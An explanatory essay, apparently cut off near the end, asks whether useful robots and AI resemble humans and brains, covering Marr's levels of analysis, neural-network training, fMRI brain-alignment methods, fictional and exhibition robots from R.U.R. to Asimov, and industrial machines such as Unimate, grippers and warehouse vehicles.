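# Humanlike robots and brainlike AI: whether useful machines resemble the people they replace

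## What it means for a machine to resemble a person or a brain

A humanoid robot has roughly the human body plan, with an upright trunk, a head, two arms and usually two legs. An artificial neural network is a program loosely based on the brain. It consists of many simple units, and training sets the strengths of the connections between them. Both are meant to do work that people do, which raises the questions of whether a useful robot will be shaped like a person and whether neural networks will come to share the structure or functions of the human brain as they become more capable.

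People have tended to confuse the two. According to Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, experts in the 1950s thought that with the right software, computers would become the artificial brains of robots, which would be cleaning floors and mowing lawns within a decade or two. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*, thinks the same mistake attracts people to both technologies today. They assume that a chatbot with fluent language can reason as a fluent person can, and that a robot with a human shape can do whatever a human body can do.

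Others use the analogy to argue about what kind of thing an AI is. *The Same Work Can Be Done in Many Different Ways*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, compares expecting an AI to work like a brain with expecting a robot arm to bleed when cut. It concedes in a footnote that an engineer can still learn something about joints and leverage from a human arm. Hurt's *AI and the Human Brain* reports the opposite view, that evolution found the best way to build intelligence and that it is no coincidence that the most biologically inspired programs have performed best.

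The analogy between bodies and minds is weak in one respect, though. People decide whether a robot has legs, but training determines most of what goes on inside a neural network. A network could therefore end up resembling a brain without anyone having copied the brain. This would be an example of convergence, in which two systems arrive at similar solutions independently. Robot bodies have no real equivalent, at least while people design them.

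### Four levels of resemblance

A machine can be like a brain in many ways, and only a fraction of them matter. Cronin (2014) made this point in *It works like the brain. So?*, complaining about journalists who used the phrase for every new AI system. A comparison is useful only if it names the respect in which two things are alike. The standard scheme for doing so comes from David Marr, a vision researcher at MIT. He argued (Marr, 1982) that nobody fully understands an information-processing device without describing it at three levels: what it computes and why, what representation and algorithm it uses, and how the hardware carries this out.

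The middle level has two things in it. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) describe it as covering both how a mechanism encodes information and how its parts are organised to produce the result. These can come apart, so it helps to count them separately, which makes four levels: task, method, internal representation and physical structure. (Marr had four levels himself in an earlier paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), but he made the extra cut lower down, between the mechanisms and the hardware.)

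Take a person adding 47 and 38 on paper, and a pocket calculator doing the same sum.

| Level | Question | Person | Pocket calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | What does it do? | Gives 85 | Gives 85 |
| Method | By what steps? | Adds 7 and 8, writes 5, carries 1, adds the tens | Usually much the same steps |
| Internal representation | In what form does it hold the information? | Decimal digits, somehow encoded in brain activity | Decimal digits, each encoded as a group of on-off signals |
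| Physical structure | What is it made of, and how is it arranged? | Living cells | Transistors on a chip |

A pocket calculator resembles a person doing addition more closely than one might guess. Marr noted that pocket calculators mostly work in decimal, while general-purpose computers convert to binary, add, and convert back. In a laptop, 47 becomes 101111, 38 becomes 100110, and the sum is 1010101. The calculator therefore differs from the person only in its hardware, whereas the laptop does the same task but also represents the numbers differently. People vary in how they add, however, and many would do this sum in their heads as 47 plus 40 minus 2, which no ordinary calculator does.

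Marr's top level also includes the reason for the task. He used the example of a shop's cash register, which adds prices rather than multiplying them. People find a bill fair, he argued, if buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't matter, splitting them into two piles doesn't change the total, and a refund cancels a purchase. These rules mathematically define addition, so anything that bills customers fairly has to add, whatever it is made of.

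On Marr's account, each level constrains the others only loosely. For example, two students built a machine out of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that plays a standard unbeatable strategy for tic-tac-toe. But hardware does make some methods more suitable than others. Biological wiring can grow in three dimensions, so a brain has something like 10,000 times as many connections as cells, while a conventional chip has about as many connections as gates. Brains are therefore suited to doing many things at once, while chips are often suited to doing them one after another.

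Different levels also call for different evidence. Checking the answers is enough to tell whether a machine does the same task as a person. Mistakes reveal more about the method. Somebody who forgets to carry, for example, will say that 47 and 38 make 75. Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio devised a procedure for judging depth by matching the images from two eyes. Experiments on human perception then convinced them that the brain doesn't use it, so they replaced the method but kept their account of the task.

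The scheme also works for bodies, though less neatly. The Conversation's *Why we talk about computers having brains* uses the example of "dishwasher", which can mean a person or an appliance. The two share a task, but the appliance sprays racks of plates with hot water instead of scrubbing them one at a time, and it has no hands. Internal representation becomes an interesting question only once a robot has to keep track of where the plates are.

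Which level matters depends on the researcher's goal. Stone (2024), in *AI versus the human brain*, divides AI researchers into scientists, who want a system that thinks like a human, and technologists, who just want one that solves the problem. Technologists need only the first level in the table.

### The artificial unit and how it learns

The unit in an artificial neural network descends from Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's 1943 model of the neuron as an on-off logic device. The unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and puts the total through a simple function. One common function leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative totals into zero.

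A unit receives the inputs 3 and 4, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. It multiplies each input by its weight, which gives 1.5 and −0.8, and adds the results to get 0.7. Because this total is positive, the unit outputs 0.7. If the second weight were −0.5, the total would be −0.5 and the output would be zero.

Now suppose the unit is meant to add. The right output was 7, so it came out 6.3 too low. Gradient descent is the procedure for fixing this. For every weight, it works out how the error would change if the weight moved slightly, and then it moves all the weights a small step in the direction that shrinks the error. Here, nudging the first weight up changes the output by three times the nudge, because the input is 3, and nudging the second changes it by four times the nudge. The second weight therefore gets the bigger push:

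- first weight: 0.5 + (0.01 × 6.3 × 3) = 0.689
- second weight: −0.2 + (0.01 × 6.3 × 4) = 0.052

The 0.01 is a step size that the programmer picks. The output is now about 2.3, which is closer to 7 but still wrong. One example isn't enough to determine the weights, since 2 and 0.25 also turn 3 and 4 into 7. Only weights of 1 and 1 work for many different pairs of numbers, and repeated small steps bring the unit's weights close to those values. The unit then does the calculator's task for any two positive numbers, without using digits or carrying.

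Real networks stack units in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. The largest networks have many billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers, mostly weights). A technique called backpropagation works backwards from the final error to find how much each weight contributed to it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) notes that this idea did not come directly from neuroscience.

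### What a neuron does that a unit doesn't

A biological neuron receives chemical signals on branching arms called dendrites. Some signals excite it and others inhibit it. If they excite it enough, it sends a sharp electrical pulse, or spike, down a long fibre, and the far end of the fibre releases chemicals onto the next cells. The unit's weighted sum is a simplified but recognisable version of this process, and its graded output roughly corresponds to how fast a neuron fires. Quanta Magazine describes a neuron in maggots, with 130 inputs and 200 outputs, that fires more the further the body stretches.

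The cartoon leaves out a lot. A unit's single number doesn't capture the timing of individual spikes. According to the same article, dendrites are so complicated that imitating one neuron takes an artificial network of five to eight layers, so one unit is a poor match for one neuron. The cartoon also omits neuromodulators, chemicals that spread more widely and act more slowly than ordinary signals and change how whole circuits behave over seconds to minutes. Mac Shine, a neurobiologist at the University of Sydney, told the magazine, "You would have no idea where to put that in a neural network."

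A brain keeps learning throughout life by changing its connections, whereas a typical language model's weights stop changing when training ends. Musser (2024), in *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works*, counts the lack of open-ended learning among such models' main shortcomings.

*Neural network models and deep learning* (2019), a primer for biologists, defends leaving all this out. The models' units are highly abstract, but biological neurons could plausibly carry out the same operations, and the abstraction lets a model perform a whole perceptual task instead of describing one cell. In terms of the four levels, this approach gives up physical structure in the hope of keeping something of the method and the representation.

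### Transformers and language models

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer treats a text as a row of positions, one for each word or piece of a word. At every layer, each position draws on others through an operation called attention, using weights that the network has learned to compute from the text. In "she checked the bill because it looked wrong", the position for "it" can draw heavily on the one for "bill". The model predicts the next piece of text, and gradient descent adjusts its parameters to improve the predictions, over as many as trillions of words and word pieces according to *Language models resemble more than just language cortex*. Developers usually then train the model further to make it useful. None of this came from studying how brains process sentences, and The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* calls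 transformers notable for how un-brain-like they are, with no internal dynamics and no ability to tell time.

### Measuring brain alignment

Whether such a network nevertheless resembles a brain on the inside is something researchers try to measure. Their term is brain alignment: how well a network's internal activity predicts or matches recordings of brain activity. (It has nothing to do with whether an AI has good values.) The usual tool is an encoding model, and Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025), in *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, give a tutorial on how to build one for functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen across the brain in small cubes, or voxels. There are about 100,000 voxels in a typical dataset. For a language model the procedure goes like this:

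1. A volunteer lies in the scanner and listens to some stories. The researchers feed the same stories to the network and save the activity of one of its layers.
2. For each voxel, a regression finds the weighted sum of the network's numbers that best tracks the recording. It includes delayed copies of those numbers, because blood oxygen lags behind the neurons. It also penalises large weights, because with hundreds or thousands of inputs a regression can otherwise fit pure noise.
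3. The fitted regression predicts the recordings for a story that played no part in the fitting. The raw score is the correlation between prediction and recording.

No model can predict fMRI recordings perfectly, because the same stimulus does not produce the same recording twice. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* lists breathing, shifts of attention and measurement noise among the reasons. The noise ceiling is the best score that any model could get given this variation. If the ceiling for a voxel is 0.5 and a model's correlation is 0.3, the model has reached 0.3 / 0.5 = 60% of the ceiling.

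Researchers estimate the ceiling by showing people the same thing more than once. The volunteers in *TRIBE* (2025) watched two films twice, and the ceiling was calculated from how well the recordings from the two viewings agreed. The ceiling is higher than that agreement because a perfect prediction has no noise of its own, so it can match a noisy recording better than a second noisy recording can. By the paper's formula, a correlation of only about 0.14 between the two recordings gives a ceiling of 0.5. *The time course of visuo-semantic representations in the human brain* (2025) used electrical recordings from the scalp, which are quicker to collect. It showed each test image 80 times and compared the average of one half of the repetitions with the average of the other half.

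A model that reaches 60% of the maximum correlation accounts for only 36% of the variance it could explain, because the ratio has to be squared. The *TRIBE* paper reports a ratio of 0.54 and describes it as 54% of explainable variance, but the squared figure is nearer 30%. Ceilings also differ between studies. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) estimates its ceiling from the agreement between different people, who vary more than one person does on two occasions. This lowers the ceiling, so the same raw score becomes a higher percentage. In some voxels, noise can push the score above 100%, according to *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (2023).

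### What a high score leaves open

According to Dupré la Tour and colleagues, a successful encoding model shows only that some of the information in the network's features is also present in the part of the brain being modeled. Their internal representations therefore overlap in part, but this doesn't show that the network and the brain use the same method.

A machine's internal workings can predict a person's brain activity even if the two use different methods. Suppose a calculator and a person in a brain scanner work through the same few hundred sums. Sums with more carrying are harder, and harder work would probably raise activity in some regions of the person's brain. The number of carries inside the calculator would then predict that activity on new sums, quite possibly well. This would be true even if the person never carried and always rounded up and subtracted instead, as long as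 the sums with more carries were also harder for that person.

*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* reanalysed three sets of brain recordings and found that simple signals (a word's position and the rate at which words arrive), together with a fixed list of numbers representing each word's meaning, accounted for over 80% of the brain activity that the language model GPT2-XL could explain. It also found a flaw in several earlier studies, which had randomly split the moments of a recording between fitting and test sets. Brain activity changes slowly, so a test moment closely resembles those a second or two away, and the test is weak if the fitting set includes them.

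The standard regression score for comparing artificial networks with brains may fail to identify the right kind of network. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) tested the score by replacing the brain with artificial networks whose design they knew. There was no noise, and the correct design was always among the candidates. The score usually favoured it, but for several layers it didn't. Layers of one purely feedforward network matched best to a network with feedback connections, so a researcher who trusted the score would have inferred feedback that wasn't there. Because the score makes this error even under ideal conditions, a small lead for one design over another on real brain data is weak evidence about how the brain is wired.

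Researchers disagree about how much of the resemblance between language models and brains survives strict controls. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, put language models through four successive tests against controls such as random features and time-shifted copies of the models' own activity, and none of the 146 final comparisons passed. The analysis did detect signals that Jia had planted, and in one dataset it could match a brain's activity profile across sessions. In a second dataset, though, one person's brain failed as a model of another's, so a language model's failure there is weak evidence against a resemblance. Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, found that the correlations persist when the network's activity is compressed to fewer dimensions and under different measures of similarity, and that they depend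 on the model having learned from human language. Both could be right if the network and the brain mostly share the meanings of words. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026), which compared listeners in Mandarin, English and French, gives some support to this explanation.

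## Humanlike robots in fiction and at exhibitions, 1920–1957

Writers described humanlike robots decades before anyone could build a useful one. The word "robot" comes from a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, who adapted it from a Czech term for forced labour at his brother Josef's suggestion. Čapek wrote the play in 1920, and it opened in Prague early the next year, according to Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*.

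### Čapek's robots

The robots in Čapek's *R.U.R.* (1921) are made of an artificial substance rather than metal. Domin, a factory director, tells a visitor, Helena Glory, that the substance behaves like living tissue but has a different chemistry. The factory mixes it like dough, keeps vats of liver and brain, spins nerves and veins in a mill, and then assembles the parts much as a car factory would. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction points out that readers today would call the result an android.

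The substance does not have to take a human shape. Domin says its inventor, old Rossum, could have used it to make a worm fifty metres long. Old Rossum made a man to prove that nobody needed God, so he copied everything, including the tonsils, the appendix and the navel. This took him ten years, and the creature lived for three days.

His nephew, young Rossum, thought this was ridiculous. He went through human anatomy looking for things to leave out, reasoning that a worker doesn't need to feel happy or play the violin to weave or calculate. Domin says in the 1923 English version, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, that the nephew "rejected man and made the Robot". He compares the robot to a petrol engine, which doesn't need decorative tassels. He also says that the best worker is the cheapest one, and that the price of a robot has fallen from $10,000 to $120 in fifteen years.

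Old Rossum wanted robots to match people at all four levels of resemblance, while his nephew cared only about the task. The nephew's robots still look like people, down to the fine hair on their faces, but Domin never claims that this is the best shape for work. The company tried making robots four metres tall, but their arms and legs kept breaking, so it went back to normal human proportions. When Helena asks why some robots are female if sex means nothing to them, Domin says there is demand for them because customers are used to female typists and housemaids.

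Young Rossum also left out too much. His robots barely feel pain, so they push their hands into machinery and cut off their fingers. Pain protects a worker from such injuries, though it had seemed unnecessary, and the company's head of research, Dr Gall, is trying to restore it "for good industrial reasons". The robots also have no sense of taste, which makes them such poor cooks that the managers prepare a guest's meal themselves. It is hard to copy only the useful parts of a person because it isn't always obvious which parts are useful.

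Restoring some of the robots' humanity has worse results. Helena wants them to be more like people, so Gall secretly changes the formula for a few hundred of them. These robots lead a revolt that leaves only one human alive.

The play is weak evidence of what Čapek expected from engineers. When critics in London concentrated on the robots, he replied that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots". According to Aberystwyth University, his point was most likely that treating people like machines turns them into machines. To make that point, Čapek needed robots that an audience could mistake for people. Helena mistakes the robot typist for a girl and then the human managers for robots, which she could not do if the robots didn't look human.

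### Televox, Eric and Elektro

Televox, the best-known early robot in the United States, began as a telephone accessory. Roy Wensley, an engineer at the electrical company Westinghouse, designed it for the power industry. According to a January 1928 newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, a large utility wanted to replace the watchmen at its small substations, which were expensive to run for the amount of current they handled.

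Televox let somebody at the power company's headquarters ring an unattended substation on an ordinary telephone and send musical tones down the line. Each tone operated switches in a box at the other end, which could turn equipment on or off and send tones back to report on its condition. *1927*, on the robot-history website Cyberneticzoo, gives the original tones as 600, 900 and 1,400 cycles per second, which a telephone line built for voices could carry. Despite its name, Televox couldn't understand speech, and photographs often show somebody blowing a tin whistle into the telephone. A report in the National Library of New Zealand describes a public demonstration in 1927 at which Televox switched on lamps, a fan, a searchlight and an automatic sweeper.

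None of this required a human figure. Three accounts agree that it was there for publicity but differ about who wanted it. According to Black Gate's *Telelux and Rastus*, the equipment already filled two boxes that looked a bit like a head and torso when stacked, and the public relations staff prodded Wensley into dressing them up. IEEE Spectrum's *Elektro the Motoman Had the Biggest Brain at the 1939 World's Fair* reports that the advertising department turned him down, and that he added the figure himself because he knew that relays and wires would bore a general audience. Wensley himself said in The Harvard Crimson's *Mechanical Man Throws Electric Switches at Sound of Its Inventor's Voice* (1928) that he had built the machine for a definite need and that "unfortunately the publicity department heard about it". He may have been protecting his reputation as a serious engineer.

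IEEE Spectrum dates the first appearance of "Herbert Televox" to 21 February 1928, in New York. He was a wallboard man with the control unit for a body, and his main trick was to unveil a portrait of George Washington. Newspapers were calling the control units mechanical "men" and "synthetic employees" by December 1927, but Black Gate dates the wallboard man to 1927 too, so it isn't certain which came first. Reporters may well have thought of a man simply because the device did a watchman's job. By January 1929, according to Papers Past's *Mechanical Man*, three units named Adam, Cain and Abel were on duty in Washington.

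In 1930 Westinghouse toured a female version, Katrina Van Televox, for a different audience. According to Cyberneticzoo's *1930*, Katrina differed from the second Herbert only in its wallboard cut-out and recorded voice, so changing the body had no effect on what the machine could do.

Eric, an English robot of 1928, had a human form from the start. William Richards and Alan Reffell built it to open a model engineering exhibition in London after the Duke of York had pulled out. It had a metal skin and the letters R.U.R. across its chest. It couldn't walk, but electric motors and pulleys let it stand up, bow, turn its head and gesture during a speech that a person supplied, probably over a radio link.

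Westinghouse also built Elektro, a more elaborate performer. Joseph Barnett, an engineer there who had met Wensley, had already built Willie Vocalite, a robot that responded to voices instead of whistles, according to Cyberneticzoo's *1931*. His group's Elektro appeared at the New York World's Fair in 1939. It stood about seven feet tall and could smoke a cigarette, blow up a balloon, count on its fingers and tell red light from green. It spoke around 700 words, all from records. An operator gave it orders through a telephone handset, but the circuits responded to the number and timing of the sounds, so nonsense with the right rhythm would have worked just as well. It "walked" by sliding on rollers in its feet.

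The appeal of Eric and Elektro depended mostly on their human shape. A machine smoking a cigarette is only impressive if it looks something like a person. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993) notes that for centuries people built automata mainly as entertainment, and that human figures always fascinated audiences most. The exhibition robots belong to that tradition, so their success is little evidence of what shape a working machine should have. At the same World's Fair, Westinghouse staged a contest between a woman washing dishes by hand and another using an electric dishwasher, a useful household machine that did not look human.

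### Asimov's three arguments

Isaac Asimov, who began publishing robot stories in 1940, was tired of plots in which robots destroyed their creators. He described his own robots as "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers". Yet most of them were still shaped like people, a choice an engineer should be able to justify.

A magazine serialised Asimov's detective novel *The Caves of Steel* in 1953, and Doubleday published it as a book in 1954. In the novel, the detective Elijah Baley asks a roboticist, Dr Gerrigel, why robots have the human form. Gerrigel answers with an argument about cost, one about the human body and one about tools.

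Gerrigel says a farmer could put a robot brain in the tractor, the reaper, the milking machine and so on, but it would be far cheaper to buy ordinary machines and a single robot that can run them all. This assumes that brains cost much more than bodies and machinery. If a brain costs 100, a robot body 5 and an ordinary machine 1, five machines with their own brains cost 505, while five ordinary machines and one robot cost 110. If the price of a brain falls to 0.1, the totals become 5.5 and 10.1, so putting a brain in every machine is cheaper. The price of machine control did later fall enormously.

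Gerrigel also overstates the saving, even on his own premise. He says using one robot would cost a fiftieth or a hundredth as much. But sharing one brain among five machines can't cut the cost by more than a factor of five. He would need at least fifty machines, and jobs such as milking would have to wait while the robot drove the tractor.

The bigger problem is that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premise. If brains are expensive, it makes sense to share one between machines, but the shared brain doesn't need legs or a face. It could sit in a cabinet and control the machinery by cable or radio. Televox had already let one person remotely operate equipment in several buildings. Clarke expected many real robots to work this way, with the processing in a safe place and simpler sensors and motors at the work site.

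Gerrigel calls the human form the most successful general-purpose form in nature, so a designer who wants a machine to do many different things fairly well should imitate it. Human bodies are versatile, and the same person can climb a ladder, thread a needle and carry a child. But the argument works only if human success comes from the body, and much of it plainly comes from the brain, from language and from learning what other people have worked out. Gerrigel half admits this when he says that humans aren't specialised except for their nervous system.

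His argument also assumes that the best general form in nature is the best that an engineer could build. Evolution had to modify existing bodies and never produced an animal with wheels, but an engineer can use wheels or add a third arm. One of Čapek's managers assumes the opposite, that the human body is very imperfect and a better machine had to replace it. Even if the human form were the best single body for doing every job, several specialised machines might do those jobs better.

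People have designed cars, chairs and cutlery for human hands, feet and proportions, and Gerrigel thinks it is easier to make robots fit these tools than to redesign them. This is his most persuasive argument, because it depends on a fact about existing tools rather than a general claim about bodies. *Using smartphones for low-cost robotics* (2018) still credits the argument to Asimov, though it dates it to the 1970s and calls it somewhat controversial. Companies that have built humanoid robots since 2021 also rely on a version of it.

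The tools argument supports building a robot that can do what the tools require. To use a kitchen knife, a robot needs a good grip and an arm at roughly the right height. To drive an unmodified car, it also needs to reach the pedals. It needs legs if there are stairs, though not necessarily two, and it never needs a face. The argument also depends on whether adapting the robots costs less than adapting the tools. Redesigning every kitchen in a country for a few robots would be absurd, but a company building a new factory can choose the robots and the tools together.

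The cost and tools arguments are stronger together. If brains are expensive, most machines will lack them and have controls for people, so a mobile robot with hands is a sensible purchase. This supports a general-purpose robot with some human dimensions, which is less than Gerrigel wanted but still a substantial conclusion. If brains become cheap, the tools argument still applies to existing equipment, but new equipment may not need an operator of any kind.

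None of this explains R. Daneel Olivaw, Baley's partner and the novel's most humanlike robot. He is an exact copy of a murdered man, and according to the University of Michigan's notes on the book, he can even eat, storing the food in a sac for later removal. He needs these features because his task is to pass as a person, whereas a farm robot could do its work without resembling one.

### Machines without a human shape

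Other writers imagined machines that did human work without having human bodies. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground rooms. They press buttons for food, music, a bath or a bed, and a worldwide Machine provides them without robot servants. When one character escapes to the surface, the Machine's repair equipment drags him back with long white tubes that resemble worms.

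In Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" (1946), a machine without limbs similarly does the office work of many clerks and librarians. A "logic" is a household set with a screen and a keyboard, connected to a central store of information. People use it for phone calls, accounts, weather forecasts and television. One faulty unit, Joe, starts answering any question, including how to commit an undetectable murder, until a repairman disconnects it.

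These two stories are only partial counterexamples, because neither machine has to walk across a room and pick something up. Forster's is built into the home, and Leinster's handles information. Robert Heinlein's *The Door into Summer* (1957) is a better test. Its hero, the engineer Dan Davis, invents Hired Girl, a machine that travels around the house cleaning floors. He then designs Flexible Frank, which has arms and can do many kinds of housework. Davis says Frank looks like a cross between a hat rack and an octopus.

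Frank does what Gerrigel wanted a humanoid robot to do, working as a general-purpose machine in an ordinary house with ordinary household objects. Heinlein accepted the premise of the tools argument but didn't conclude that the machine should look like a person. He still kept the idea of a servant, as the names show, and Leinster's Joe also has a person's name. These writers seem to have found it easier to give up the human body than the human role.

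A handful of stories can't show how common such machines were in fiction. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, robots in the genre usually have a more or less human form. This is partly because readers call Daneel a robot but don't usually use the word for Forster's Machine or Leinster's logics, so a survey of fictional "robots" will find mostly humanlike ones. People widely assumed that a robot would look like a person, but the assumption was much weaker for the broader group of machines that did a person's work.

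### Why the human figure prevailed

One explanation is that the humanlike robot is an old idea. Clarke traces it to two traditions: legends about artificial people, such as the golem, a clay figure that comes to life, and the mechanical figures that craftsmen built to entertain. The anthropologist Kathleen Richardson (2013), in *The truth is no stranger than fiction when it comes to robots*, connects robots with dolls and with figurines at least 35,000 years old, and argues that the desire to represent human beings is universal. This may be right, but the desire alone doesn't explain why robots look human, because people with the same desire also invented looms and washing machines that don't.

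In *Robots, Slaves, and the Paradox of the Human Condition* (2016), the philosopher Paul Richard Blum argues that robots fill the same position as slaves as slaveholders conceive of them, with human features but no freedom to act for themselves. As direct evidence, he cites Asimov's story "Runaround", in which engineers have given early robots "healthy slave complexes" and a robot answers questions with "Yes, Master". Around 1930, Westinghouse made the association explicit with Rastus, a robot that it dressed as a caricature of a Black farm labourer.

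A writer who imagines a robot replacing a worker will tend to give it a human shape. *The Caves of Steel* opens with R. Sammy, a robot that has taken a young man's job carrying messages around a police department. A telephone could have delivered the messages, but Asimov's magazine editor had suggested a story about robots taking human jobs, and a robot walking around the office makes the loss visible in a way that a telephone wouldn't. The slave model still explains the robot's role better than its body. Blum himself remarks that a robot of any shape has to function as its makers designed it, and most of Asimov's puzzles about obedience would work with a robot that didn't look human.

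The needs of the stage explain the robots' human shape more directly. The 1923 script of *R.U.R.* specifies expressionless faces and precise mechanical movements, which actors in any theatre could provide. Film used actors too, and in Fritz Lang's *Metropolis* (1927) Brigitte Helm played both the heroine and the robot that impersonates her. A machine made of pipes and switches would have been harder to stage and much harder to give lines to. Forster and Leinster wrote prose, which probably helps explain why they did without the human shape.

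A robot in a drama doesn't need a human body; a few human traits are enough. Clarke points out that audiences later took warmly to HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and to R2-D2, the *Star Wars* robot that looks like a rubbish bin. But in the 1920s actors were the cheapest way to put a robot in front of an audience, and *R.U.R.* and *Metropolis* did a lot to establish what people thought a robot was.

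These explanations concern audiences, employers and authors, and have little to do with which shape works best. Fiction could influence engineers without determining what they built. Joseph Engelberger, whose company made the first industrial robot, traced his fascination with robots to reading Asimov's *I, Robot* as a teenager, according to Clarke. He was 25 when the book came out, so he had presumably read the stories earlier in magazines. The robot he later sold, Unimate, was a single mechanical arm.

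## The robots that factories, warehouses and homes adopted

Unimate, the mechanical arm that Engelberger sold, started work in 1961 at a General Motors plant in Trenton, New Jersey. According to Assembly Magazine, the plant made door handles, gearshift knobs and other fittings for car interiors. A die-casting press there forced molten metal into moulds, and Unimate took out the hot castings and stacked them. It had no head, legs or eyes. The Henry Ford, the museum that now owns it, lists it in *Robot, First Unimate Robot Ever Installed on an Assembly Line, 1961* as about 1.6 metres high and 3,000 pounds, roughly as tall as a person and as heavy as a car. Smithsonian Magazine's *How Robots Left the Lab and Started Helping Humans* puts the weight at 4,000 pounds and the price at $25,000.

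### Unimate

The inventor George Devol applied for the patent, *Programmed article transfer*, in 1954. Devol wrote that human workers could switch to a new job instantly, but their wages were high. The automatic machines of the time used cams, shaped wheels that push a lever through one fixed movement as they turn. Each new job needed its own machine, so cams paid off only for tasks that a factory repeated a huge number of times. Devol wanted something in between, a "more or less general purpose machine" that its owner could set up for one job and later change to another.

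He solved this by recording the movements. In the patent's design, a strip beside the arm carries a different code for each small unit of travel, an inch in Devol's example. A magnetic drum holds a list of the positions the arm should visit. A sensor reads the code at the arm's current position, a circuit compares it with the next code on the drum, and the arm keeps moving until the two match. A fast, heavy arm would overshoot, so the list can include an earlier position at which to slow down. To get from position 5 to position 40, for example, the arm might travel quickly to 36 and then move slowly for the last four inches. Changing the job means erasing the drum and recording a new list.

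Unimate's makers designed it to do this without a computer because computers were too expensive for a commercial robot, according to Brooks (2021) in *The Origin of Robot Arm Programming Languages*. The arm moved through the same positions repeatedly and made no decisions.

This was enough because the press left each casting in the same place, so the arm did not need the eyes and fingers that people use to find things. The job mainly required strength, a long reach and a tolerance for heat and boredom. Unimate could reach seven feet and place an object to within 0.05 inches, or about 1.3 millimetres, according to Inventors Digest. If somebody had moved the press a foot to the left, the arm would have kept grasping at the old spot, but factories rarely move their presses. The same approach worked for spot welding, where a car body stops at the same point on the line each time.

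Unimate did the same task as the worker it replaced but otherwise had very little in common with a person. Even its arm only loosely resembled a human one. The patent shows a beam with no elbow that telescopes in and out and moves up and down on an elevator.

The patent never uses the word "robot" (Tedium, 2018), and Devol and Engelberger hesitated to use it at first. Inventors Digest reports that they called the machine a manipulator before they decided to take advantage of the public's fascination with robots. Westinghouse had given Televox a wallboard body for much the same reason, but Devol and Engelberger adopted the word without giving their machine a humanlike body.

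### Ernst's hand

In the same year, Heinrich Ernst, a doctoral student at MIT, tried to build a machine that could handle objects that weren't in a known place. His adviser was Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Ernst connected a mechanical arm and hand to the TX-0, an early transistorised computer, and described the result in his thesis, *MH-1, a computer-operated mechanical hand* (1961). A person gave the system a goal, and the computer had to perceive the objects in front of it and work out what to do. Ernst said a human normally performed these tasks as the link between a computer and the physical world. The system picked up blocks and stacked them.

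Ernst's machine resembled a person more than Unimate did, at least roughly, because its method was humanlike as well as its task. It was also far less useful, since it needed a research computer for tasks a toddler can do. Unimate used a magnetic drum to do an adult's job.

Later researchers pursued Ernst's goal for decades with limited commercial effect. In the late 1960s Victor Scheinman, a mechanical engineer at Stanford, designed an electric arm that could measure and apply forces, which helps with jobs like fitting a pin into a hole. Brooks wrote in 2021 that the vast majority of industrial arms still couldn't do this. Most of the growth in factory robots happened while the typical robot could barely sense what it was holding, though that is changing. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, now credits machine vision and better sensing with opening up new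 uses for robots.

### Grippers and suction cups

The most common robot hand has two jointless fingers that stay parallel as they slide together or apart. Engineers developed this design in the mid-1960s, and Brooks reports in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that one German company, Schunk, sells more than 1,000 varieties of it. Researchers have built many hands with jointed, humanlike fingers, but he says nobody has made one with enough force, robustness and working life for real industrial use.

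Brooks has sold two-fingered grippers and argues against today's humanoid robots, so he isn't neutral. Schunk's catalogue is still good evidence of what factories buy.

The reasons are mostly mechanical. A finger with several joints needs motors or cables small enough to fit inside it, and small parts are weaker and wear out sooner. A factory gripper may close thousands of times in a shift, and one broken cable stops the line. Cost presumably matters too. A parallel gripper makes only one movement, so one motor or air cylinder can drive it, while a hand with five jointed fingers has a dozen or more joints to move and control. Those extra joints let a person use scissors and then button a shirt, but a machine that picks up the same casting all day doesn't need them.

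The other common robot hand is the suction cup, which looks nothing like a human hand. Factories often have a supply of compressed air, and blowing it through a narrow passage lowers the pressure there enough to draw air out of the cup. The surrounding atmosphere then presses the cup and the object together with a force equal to the pressure difference multiplied by the cup's area. A cup 5 centimetres across has an area of about 0.002 square metres. Removing half the air creates a pressure difference of about 50,000 pascals, which gives a force of roughly 100 newtons. That is enough to hold up about 10 kilograms, though a careful engineer would lift much less.

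A suction cup needs only one reasonably smooth surface, so it can lift a box by the top out of a crate packed too tightly for fingers to fit between the boxes. It works poorly on things that let air through, such as a net of oranges.

Companies that ship goods can get around this by changing what the cup has to lift. Brooks says that soft packaging and suction cups have evolved together, and that suction is now the easiest and fastest way to grab the soft parcels delivered to homes. He gives no figures, and robots are probably not the only reason for soft parcels, which are also lighter and take up less room than boxes. Still, the parcel turned out to be easier to change than the hand, and a designer who set out to copy the human hand would not have considered changing the parcel.

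### Vehicles that carry the shelves

Warehouses have gone further and changed how the work is organised. Traditionally, a worker walks to the right shelf, takes an item and walks back. Kiva Systems, an American company that Amazon bought in 2012, built vehicles that bring the shelves to the worker. Each vehicle is a low, flat box on wheels that drives under a free-standing set of shelves, lifts it slightly off the floor and carries it to a person at the edge of the storage area. That person picks out the item, and the vehicle takes the shelves away. The vehicle works out its position by scanning coded stickers on the floor.

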